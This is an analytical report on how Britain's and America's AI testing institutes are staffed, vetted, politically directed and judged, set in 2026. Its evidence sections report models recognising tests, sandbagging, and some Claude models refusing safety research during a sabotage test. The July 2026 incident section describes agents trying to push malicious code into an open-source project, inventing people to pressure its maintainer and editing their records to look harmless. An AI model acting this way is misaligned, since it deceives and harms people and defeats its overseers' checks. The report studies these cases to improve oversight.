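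The centre's troubles continued into 2026, and not all of them were caused by cuts. ABC News reported in November that staff had left, but did not say how many. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then ran the centre as acting director. Staff who joined at the start of the year could have had three bosses before their one-year trial period ended.

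The EU AI Office has recruited technology specialists as contract agents in "function group IV", the Commission's category for graduate-level work. Contract agents have fixed terms and less security than permanent EU officials, and their pay follows a scale that applies throughout the EU institutions. The office therefore can't simply choose to pay someone who tests AI models twice as much as a graduate in another department.

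### Two years or a career?

Some of UK AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. They expect to return to a company or university after a few years. Short terms have advantages for a testing team. Companies hold most of the newest knowledge of frontier models, and a steady flow of recruits brings some of it into government. People are also more willing to take a large pay cut for two years than for the rest of their working lives.

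Short terms also mean constant recruitment. A team of 100 people who each stay for two years has to replace 50 of them every year, compared with 25 if they stay for four. If a new engineer needs three months to learn the software, the security rules and how a ministry works, that takes up an eighth of a two-year term but only a sixteenth of a four-year one. Large projects are hard to fit into either. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which is more than a fifth of a 24-month appointment, and the people who know the network's faults could leave before the institute has finished using it.

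Neither institute publishes a turnover rate for its technical staff, so the best evidence is turnover among senior leaders. Geoffrey Irving spent about two years as UK AISI's chief scientist. The institute's careers page lists Yarin Gal as its former research director, and the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* showed in October 2026 that it was seeking a replacement. Jade Leung had stepped back as chief technology officer a few weeks earlier. Changes in three of the most senior technical posts in such a short time would disrupt most organisations. But leaders often move for personal reasons, as Irving and Leung did, and their departures don't show that engineers are leaving at the same rate.

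The 15 appointments on the Commission's list are a better test of whether the exceptions work as a quick way into the civil service for recruits who then stay. Most of those terms should end during 2027. The Commission must approve any extension of the appointments it approved at this level, and recruits would usually have to win an open competition to stay permanently. If most of them leave, UK AISI will have to repeat the hiring process with people who know less about its work.

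Limited prospects for promotion may lead some engineers to leave. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures can cause frustration in the British government. The published pay scale for engineers at UK AISI ends at £145,000, and The New York Times reported that only senior leaders can earn more. Even an excellent engineer who does not want to manage people can therefore advance only by leaving. Permanent posts also have a drawback, because someone who left a company in 2024 and has not trained a model since may soon be testing systems they no longer understand.

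A mix of short-term and permanent jobs would make the most sense. Researchers who study the newest models could come for two or three years. The engineers who maintain Inspect, run the simulated networks and keep the records from past tests should have good reasons to stay, since other people's work depends on what they remember. The current pay system gives them rather weak reasons. UK AISI could strengthen them at modest cost by counting part of the allowance towards the pensions of people who stay beyond their first term, or by adding a level above the seventh for engineers who don't manage anyone.

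### Calling in outsiders during a crisis

Even a stable team of 100 would be too small for some emergencies. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI considers how the American government could bring in outside experts within days, for instance after the theft of a powerful model or during an AI-enabled cyberattack. It argues that hiring more permanent staff wouldn't be enough. Keeping hundreds of specialists at salaries close to those of companies would be extremely expensive and probably impossible under federal pay ceilings, and most of them would have no emergency to work on most of the time.

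The existing ways to borrow people all have gaps:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of an expert with a university or non-profit, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but have no way to share the cost, so either the expert or the agency has to bear the difference in pay.

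Even these faster methods routinely take three to six months. If an agency had started hiring an outside expert when the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became known, the expert would probably have arrived in October at the earliest.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose and vet experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. Members would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The corps might belong to the White House, NIST, or the energy or homeland security department. The institute thinks this is perhaps the only one of its six recommendations that could come close to solving the problem on its own.

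The other five proposals are easier to adopt. Agencies would list the AI experts they already have and add clauses to existing contracts letting them call on a contractor's staff in a crisis. They would also get faster security checks, a new legal power to hire from companies, and recruiters who understand the subject. Listing the experts seems an obvious first step, because it costs little and would show how many outsiders the government needs. Without such a list, several agencies could spend the first days of a crisis competing for the same few people.

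Members of a reserve corps would still face a conflict between their two employers. Many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies, and federal rules might require them to sell or to stay out of decisions that affect those companies. Few people would sell shares that could be worth millions in order to serve for a few weeks. If an emergency involved one company's model, the engineers who understood it best would work for that company, which would need them as badly as the government did. Job protection would stop the company from firing an engineer who left to serve, but it wouldn't settle whose interests the engineer should put first when deciding, for example, whether to shut the model down.

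## How do nationality rules, security clearance and political direction limit the work?

An engineer willing to accept government pay may still be ineligible for the job because of their nationality, or may have lived abroad too long to get clearance for some of the documents it involves. Experience at an AI company can be the reason someone gets a post or loses one. Once a team is in place, elected politicians have a large say in which risks it studies and who may read its findings.

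### Who may apply

CAISI employs only American citizens, according to NIST. Britain's AI Security Institute tells applicants that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, but that non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. British and Irish citizens meet them, as do Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain and some Europeans who have settled there.

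An American research engineer could therefore build and run the British institute's tests, but would normally need a second nationality to join the strategy team that explains those tests to ministers. A British engineer couldn't take any job at CAISI.

The American rule shuts out many people whom OpenAI and Anthropic can hire, since many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign citizens. But it makes planning easier. American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so everyone at CAISI can at least apply for one. The British institute can choose from a much larger pool, but some of its hires will later be unable to see secret material.

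### Who may see what

Two levels of British vetting matter most here. For the Security Check, which gives regular access to secret material, investigators look at criminal, financial and security records. For Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to top-secret material, they also interview the applicant at length about money, relationships and habits, and talk to people who know them. The Security Check usually takes weeks and Developed Vetting months.

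Applicants normally need about five years' residence in Britain for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because investigators need a record to examine. Departments can make exceptions, but without one, a researcher who moved to London for a two-year appointment would still be three years short of the residence needed for a Security Check when the appointment ended.

Peter Wallich, the former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider that long and restrictive clearance procedures can keep experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Most of the testing can still go ahead because the institute designs many of its tests to avoid secrets. For example, it asked a model about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Clearance becomes a problem when officials want to compare a test result with secret information.

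Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in 6 of 10 runs, and officials meet to discuss whether a real network with a secret weakness is in danger. The engineer who ran the test arrived from Brazil a year ago and doesn't have the clearance to attend, so a colleague who does presents the result. Someone asks whether the model would still succeed if a security team was watching. The colleague knows that nobody defended the simulated network, but not that the model set off alarms in nearly every run. The engineer saw this in the transcripts but left it out of a one-page summary because nobody had asked about defenders. The colleague can't phone the engineer to check, because explaining why the question matters could reveal the real network's weakness. The engineer may later get an unexplained request to repeat the test with defenders.

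The institute could reduce this problem by assigning someone with clearance to each sensitive project from the start, who would then have read the transcripts before the meeting. It could also ask engineers for a longer note on the test's weak points. Officials who know how a test works are more likely to notice a missing caveat, and Wallich says that training he developed with a colleague at the institute has reached more than 400 civil servants. But an engineer who never hears which details mattered will still find it hard to design the next test around them.

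The case for vetting is still strong, because the institute's staff know how to get dangerous advice out of commercial models, and a foreign intelligence service would want that knowledge. But the residence rule measures how easily British investigators can check someone's past, which is only loosely related to whether that person is trustworthy.

In the United States, more of the testing has become secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). A company might therefore not learn everything the government had found about its model, which would make the faults harder to fix.

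### People from the companies

Both institutes recruit from the industry they test. Many of the British institute's staff came from leading companies and academic laboratories. Paul Christiano joined the American institute's first leadership team as head of AI safety, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release. He still held the government post in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

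Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which questions to ask about it, and there are few places to learn this outside AI companies. An institute that refused to hire from these companies would depend more on what they chose to explain. But former employees may own shares in their old company, have close friends there or want to go back. A tester who hopes to return to OpenAI has a reason to judge a borderline finding about its model leniently, or one about a competitor's model unusually harshly.

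American criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics rules also generally keep them out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. British civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department. After they leave, some need permission to take an outside job, and the department can attach conditions that last up to two years.

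Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, dealt with the most obvious kind of conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic, so a harsh report on the company could no longer cost him money. Selling a stake doesn't remove the influence of friendships or of opinions formed over years in the same small field. Disclosure rules handle those badly because nobody lists them on a form.

Keeping people away from their former employers' models would help, but it would leave a small team with fewer people for some tests. In May 2026 the American centre had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An engineer who had recently worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stay out of tests of two of the five companies' models, and might be the person who understood those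 models best. A more practical rule would let that engineer help design a test but have someone without ties to the company score it.

Conflicts of interest can also arise well above the engineers. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that Musk's company xAI signed an agreement to work with the American institute in early 2025, while his cost-cutting team, DOGE, was threatening the institute's future. Musk was connected both to a company the institute might test and to an effort that could have closed it. The institute survived that round, which Axios attributes to pressure from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Relying on industry support is awkward for a body that tests the industry's models.

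### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on what happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the entry formalities. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reports that he was replaced four days into the job, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic.

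The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The Post's explanation is more specific and fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain, though the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the Post is right, the objection to Burns had little to do with the usual conflict-of-interest rules, under which he could have sold any shares and stayed out of decisions about his old employer.

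The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that Fall had also worked on defence programmes in the White House and been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He had spent much of his career in government science, so his appointment did not raise the same worry about ties to an AI company.

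Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had introduced him as the centre's next director without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent director.

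By the end of September, NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. The only opening it mentioned was a research fellowship, run through the National Academies, with the Applied Systems team. The freeze may have been due more to money than to politics, since Congress had yet to approve the larger budget the administration wanted. A team without a permanent head would also find it hard to plan new posts.

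The White House then sought closer control of the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The plan may therefore have formalised an influence they already had.

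By early November, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The agency did not say whether the three had moved. On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would temporarily run Cairncross's office while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation as national cyber director. Trump had already put Clayton in charge of coordinating AI policy in October. If the plan went ahead unchanged, some of the centre's senior staff would answer partly to the head of the intelligence agencies.

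Supporters of the move told the AP that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because according to Transformer, the centre was only marginally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although its staff seem to have tested the technology days earlier. Engineers who work closer to the president's advisers might at least hear about such a decision in time to contribute.

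Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry, though the AP did not describe a case in which anyone had done so. Informal reporting adds to the concern because there may be no record of who asked for a change. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving the work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

### What changed when Britain chose "security"

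The British institute changed its name shortly after the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025). The staff of the American institute were not invited. A government can hardly plan such a name change in a few days, although the timing made it look as though Britain was following Washington.

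Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. The government also said that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study crime, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Wallich told GovInsider that the new name reflects a focus on larger-scale risks, including cyberattacks, and on resilience to them.

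The institute's publications are a fair test of Kyle's promise, as are those of its American counterpart, whose leaders also announced changes of direction.

| Change | Examples of published work before | Examples of published work after |
|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025: "safety" becomes "security" | Tests of Claude with the American institute; early examples of bias in AI systems; the Inspect software | Large studies of political persuasion; trends across more than 30 models; hacking ranges; detection of sandbagging |
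| US, June 2025: "safety" leaves the name | Tests of Claude with the British institute | Assessments of Chinese models; studies of agent hijacking and cheating; guidance on benchmarks |
| US, June 2026: pause on public reports | DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment; agreements with the General Services Administration and the non-profit OpenMined | GLM-5.2 assessment in July; by November, no research reports |

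Kyle's promise has mostly held. The institute still studies biological weapons, hacking and AI that escapes human control, and its directors' letter of November 2026 was mainly about a subject most people would call safety. Its largest persuasion study came out ten months after the name changed. Bias is the main subject the institute no longer visibly works on, and none of the teams it now advertises is dedicated to it.

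The obvious objection is that a biased system can hurt people even if nobody uses it for an attack. If an employer uses AI to sort job applications and it marks down women, thousands of people might lose a chance of work before any criminal uses a model to build a virus. Ministers can reply that Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, while few public bodies besides the institute can test whether a model can take over a network. That division of work is sensible as long as those regulators have their own engineers.

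### Two changes of direction in Washington

Lutnick was blunter than Kyle when he renamed the American institute. Mitchell reports him saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would now evaluate and improve American innovation while keeping it secure. A month later, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework.

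Critics had already attacked the planned staff cuts of February 2025. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the cuts would badly damage the government's ability to study serious risks. But the centre kept much of its technical programme, and its studies of hijacked agents would have suited the institute before it was renamed.

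The centre's choice of models to write about changed more. Its best-known assessments since the summer of 2025 have covered Chinese systems, and the administration asked for tests of whether those systems repeat Communist Party talking points. It is reasonable to want to know this about a model that federal agencies might use. But however careful the tests are, a reader who sees detailed reports on the faults of Chinese models and hardly any on American ones may conclude that the American models have fewer faults, when the government has merely published less about them.

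By May 2026 the administration had become more interested in testing. Axios reports that the centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed its website's description of the three new agreements without explaining why.

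In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The usual security reasons for keeping test results private support a pause. But the government has been just as secretive about its methods, and did not release the testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

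The pause was partial. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out in July, which suggests that officials were still willing to publicise a Chinese model's weaknesses, though one report is weak evidence of a policy. Partners could also still publish. Scale AI released its chemistry test in October, FedScoop reports, after the centre's own researchers had stopped publishing.

The latest change of name has probably affected the research least. Trump said that "super intelligence" was more accurate than "artificial intelligence" and that he disliked the word "artificial". His order of 29 September directed the executive branch to use the new term wherever the law allows and not to acknowledge the old one (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). For most engineers this means editing documents, but it also complicates technical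 writing because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. A measurement agency now has to apply almost the same word to every chatbot, even weak ones, and its British colleagues will have to work out which meaning it intends.

### Why politicians should have some control

Engineers should not choose all their own questions. Without political direction, they could spend public money on the risks they find most interesting and neglect those that worry other people more. Voters who disagree with the government's priorities can remove a minister but not a research engineer. A minister also has to weigh things that no test measures, such as jobs, hospital budgets and relations with an ally.

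A minister who asks for more work on fraud and less on bias is making a political choice that voters can judge, but asking an engineer to change a failed test to a pass hides the facts voters need. Decisions about publication are the hardest to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a report was withheld responsibly or to avoid embarrassment.

British ministers also have considerable control over publication. They approve the institute's reports on new models, and the directors' letter of November 2026 was published because Andy Burnham asked for it to be. A prime minister who disliked its conclusion could have kept it private. The British institute's openness has therefore depended partly on the politicians it has worked for, and a future government could change how much it publishes without passing a law.

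Legislation would offer more protection. In the summer of 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the American centre's existing duties into law, raise its authorised budget to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. According to Transformer, some members of Congress had discussed moving it to a different department, because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful product. Energy was one candidate, since it has national security expertise and supercomputers. A move would further disrupt a staff that has already been through a lot of disruption. A legal mandate seems more urgent, because it would require a president who wanted to abolish the centre to persuade Congress.

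Congress already provides some of this protection. Its members helped save the institute's staff in 2025. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House to ask that the centre be allowed to publish as much as possible, and he supported the NSA's new role in the same letter. By August other members were asking why the reports had stopped. They knew to ask because they had seen earlier reports. If the centre published a list of every model it tested, with dates, Congress would know what to ask for even when the findings had to stay secret.

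## How reliable is the evidence, and does policy follow it?

A test result can mislead politicians even when they publish it in full. Sampling error is the easiest problem to spot, because engineers can report a confidence interval with the score. But the interval doesn't show whether the test was badly designed, and a badly designed test can repeatedly produce the same wrong answer.

### Low scores from capable models

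A model can fail a hacking test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability, and a minister who hears about the failure may wrongly conclude that the model can't hack. UK AISI addresses this mainly by testing under generous conditions, with large token budgets and some of the companies' filters off. Until July 2026 it also gave agents open internet access on its simulated networks, because a human attacker would have it.

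Larger budgets have repeatedly raised models' scores, which makes the effort worthwhile but is also a reason to doubt any particular score. If a model was still solving more tasks each time the testers raised the budget, they stopped before finding its limit. A minister could take a model's failure more seriously if doubling the budget had made no difference.

Faults in the test can hide ability too. In some of its July runs, the AI Security Institute gave agents faulty instructions that made the task falsely appear to have no solution within its rules. A model that stopped there would have scored zero, whatever its skill. The institute is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These should catch broken tasks, but they can't reveal a better set of tools that nobody has thought to try.

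### High scores from easy tests

A test can also exaggerate a danger by leaving out whatever makes the real task hard. In August 2025 METR, the independent evaluator, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic checks 38 per cent of the time, but human reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use. Newer models program much better, but their scores on automatic checks may still overstate what they can do.

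Hacking tests have a similar gap. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over the Zero Energy network, and nobody was defending it. Suppose a real security team had a 5 per cent chance in each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it. The chance that the attack would last long enough to succeed is

0.95^15.4 ≈ 0.45.

If the team's chance were 20 per cent an hour, the attack would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The test result is the same in both cases, so a minister can't tell from it which is closer to the truth. Even 3 per cent would be worrying if an attacker could cheaply try hundreds of companies.

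UK AISI has responded by building more realistic networks, such as Zero Energy. Adding human defenders would be a bigger improvement, but it would be expensive. A team would have had to be on duty for more than 180 hours to cover the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Follow-up studies also help. The institute's persuasion researchers needed one to find that most of the AI's effect faded.

### Models that recognise a test

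Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere, so UK AISI tries to make some of its tests look like ordinary work. Nexairi Mentis, a technology website, describes one in which the institute gave four models coding jobs inside a simulated AI laboratory and watched for attempts to sabotage research. The models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do safety research, so the test could not show whether they would have sabotaged the work they refused.

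That disguise worked on models from late 2025. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the institute's tests in 85 per cent of runs. The two results come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend, but they suggest that testers can't keep relying on the same disguise.

Tests provide less useful evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 200 runs. By the usual rule of thumb, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. If the model recognised 85 per cent of those runs as tests, only 30 of them show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and the upper limit rises to 3/30, or 10 per cent. Even that figure may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

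A model that recognises a test of its abilities might also sandbag, or fail on purpose. In the institute's December 2025 exercise, one team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a single correct example usually brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved honest models. Government testers normally can't retrain a company's closed model either.

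### Tests that wear out and results that age

Once a model solves every task in a test, later models can't score any higher, so a minister who sees full marks twice in a row might think that progress has stopped. UK AISI replaces these tests with harder ones. In July it ran seven models on both an old simulated network and a new one, which helps engineers work out what a score on one would mean on the other. But models are improving faster than engineers can replace the tests. Two models already solve Zero Energy every time, though it took five months to build.

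Even an accurate result soon stops describing the best models. If a briefing gives the best models' time horizon for hacking, the institute's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time means that the figure will be too low by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

after six months and by almost six after a year. With the institute's earlier estimate of eight months, the errors would be about 1.7 and 2.8. Reports on trends help, because a minister can use a growth rate to correct an old figure, but the correction depends on a rate that the institute itself revised sharply within three months. Printing a date for a repeat test next to each result would be a cheap precaution.

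### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents meant to attack a simulated network had also been acting on the real internet since 25 July. The institute says it ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

The institute's investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

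| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it.

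Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs, compared with 8 per cent for all the models together. Neither figure is a good guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left, so the runs were not independent. Eastern Eye made the problem look broader by reporting that 10 of 122 AI systems had targeted real websites, when the institute had tested seven models and two were responsible.

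The agents got online through internet access the institute had given them to download tools, not by breaking out of their sandbox. The institute had also switched off the companies' protections against hacking and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not told the agents what they must not do online. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on this case and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." The institute largely agrees. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic, but it was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

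The institute could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent may have behaved badly because it thought everything it met was part of the exercise, whereas testers usually worry that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. If so, the incident is better evidence about the test's design than about the model's willingness to deceive. The maintainer was still affected, though, and an agent in ordinary use could make the same mistake.

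The institute announced several changes:

- Engineers must now justify internet access for each test, and are building tighter controls on what agents can reach.
- New monitoring will watch tests as they run and flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit the possible damage in advance.
- Staff are searching past tests for similar behaviour that they may have missed.

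Eastern Eye reports that the institute suspended further tests of Mythos and notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator of the incident. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, but neither organisation had published one by early December.

The later Zero Energy tests gave the models no internet access, which is consistent with the new rule but made the tests less like a real attack, since a criminal's agent could look things up and download tools. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access to measure what models could really do, and it admits that it should have reconsidered as they became more capable. It now has to make the tests realistic again without that risk, probably by imitating useful parts of the internet inside the sandbox.

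### Informing without compelling

Better tests would not give UK AISI more power to act on the results. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not get access to some models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to provide it. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, argued that UK AISI had built world-class skills but still depended on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model caused harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

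The criticism grew during the autumn. In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In October, Taylor asked in The House, a magazine about Parliament, whether the institute was still fit for purpose (2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute*). Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but thought it was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

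The most detailed case came in November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Companies don't have to give the institute new models, provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents, and the government lacks the power to halt a release. The committee also pointed out that a company doesn't have to act when its own assessment of a model differs from the institute's.

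These gaps need different remedies. A law forcing companies to hand over models would have helped in September 2026, when the institute lost access for 17 days, but it would not stop a company that cooperated fully from releasing a model after seeing an alarming result. The blogger oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but has no power to respond if the developer ignores the advice.

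Needing a developer's consent could also affect what testers write. The institute published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour in August, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the next month without giving the institute access beforehand. Nobody has shown that the two are connected, and the institute had suspended its own tests of Mythos by then. But testers who know they could lose access at any time have a reason to soften their reports, and readers can't tell whether they have.

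### The case for voluntary testing

Ministers have consistently defended the voluntary system. When asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026, a minister told MPs that close collaboration with companies had let the institute test more than 30 models and was "the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The minister added that companies were using the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

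Speed is a good argument for testing without a law. Britain's testers had examined 16 models by January 2025, while the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A British law written in 2023 would have had to define a proper test when hardly anyone in government had run one. Engineers could learn by trial and error partly because a mistaken result had no legal consequences. Companies may also have shared more with testers who could not fine them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want the institute to do much more than test models before release, still call it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Byrne's committee agrees that voluntary cooperation made the institute's work possible.

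That is a strong defence of the choice Britain made in 2023, but a weaker defence of keeping the same system now. The institute already has the skills, and its staff would still have them if Parliament passed a law. Trust also proved fragile in September, and access returned only after the Trump administration reversed its request that companies hold back new models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

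A British law might not have prevented that dispute either. Byrne's committee notes that most developers of the leading models are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but a company facing both that ban and a conflicting request from the American president might launch later in Britain. The ban would work best if the EU and other large markets also required testing.

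Much of the disagreement is therefore about how companies would react if the law required them to give testers access. Testers could end up knowing less if companies responded through lawyers and disclosed only the legal minimum. If companies kept cooperating much as they do now, the law would mostly protect access at times when they became less willing to give it. Britain could reduce the risk of losing cooperation by giving the legal power to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests, and keeping the testers as advisers. It already has a similar split in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another can ground an airline. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that the regulator might read the testers' reports.

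The government's position has become less firm. After the July incident, Narayan told Reuters he would look at regulation if it became a better way to protect the public, but didn't want to obsess over the mechanism, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had anything similar. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* also describes him as defending the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

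### How to tell whether a finding changed a decision

Since the institute can't compel anyone, its value to policy depends on whether people act differently because of its findings. Outsiders can check whether a finding reached the decision-maker before the decision was settled, whether the decision cites the finding or contains something that is hard to explain without it, and whether something else would have led to the same decision.

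A citation is weaker evidence than it looks, because ministers often cite research in support of things they have already decided. Suppose a minister cites the institute in 90 per cent of the decisions it influenced and 60 per cent of those it didn't. Someone who thought the chance of influence was 50 per cent should raise it only to

0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

Suppose an early draft of the decision survives and shows that a minister changed it to match a test result. If such evidence exists for 30 per cent of decisions that tests influenced and 3 per cent of those they did not, finding it raises the chance that the test influenced this decision from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a dated draft would be stronger evidence of influence than several speeches praising the tests.

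### The letter to business leaders

The first policy decision to examine is the ministers' letter of 15 April 2026, which warned businesses that new AI models were making cyberattacks easier. The institute's tests may have informed the letter. The institute had just published its findings on Claude Mythos, and the government's announcement, in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), refers to the institute's recent analysis of Mythos and similar models.

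But the letter had other causes. According to the same announcement, it followed news that some new models might find weak defences at unprecedented speed. Anthropic had announced Mythos before the institute published anything. Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, published his own letter in the Financial Times at the same time, urging organisations to improve their security. Ministers might well have written to businesses even if the institute had never tested the model.

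The institute more plausibly affected how confident the ministers were. Without its test, the government would have had to repeat a company's description of its own product, which might have been exaggerated for publicity. An independent result made the warning easier to defend. This was useful, though sending a letter is an easy decision because it commits nobody to spending money or changing a law.

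### The October policy statement

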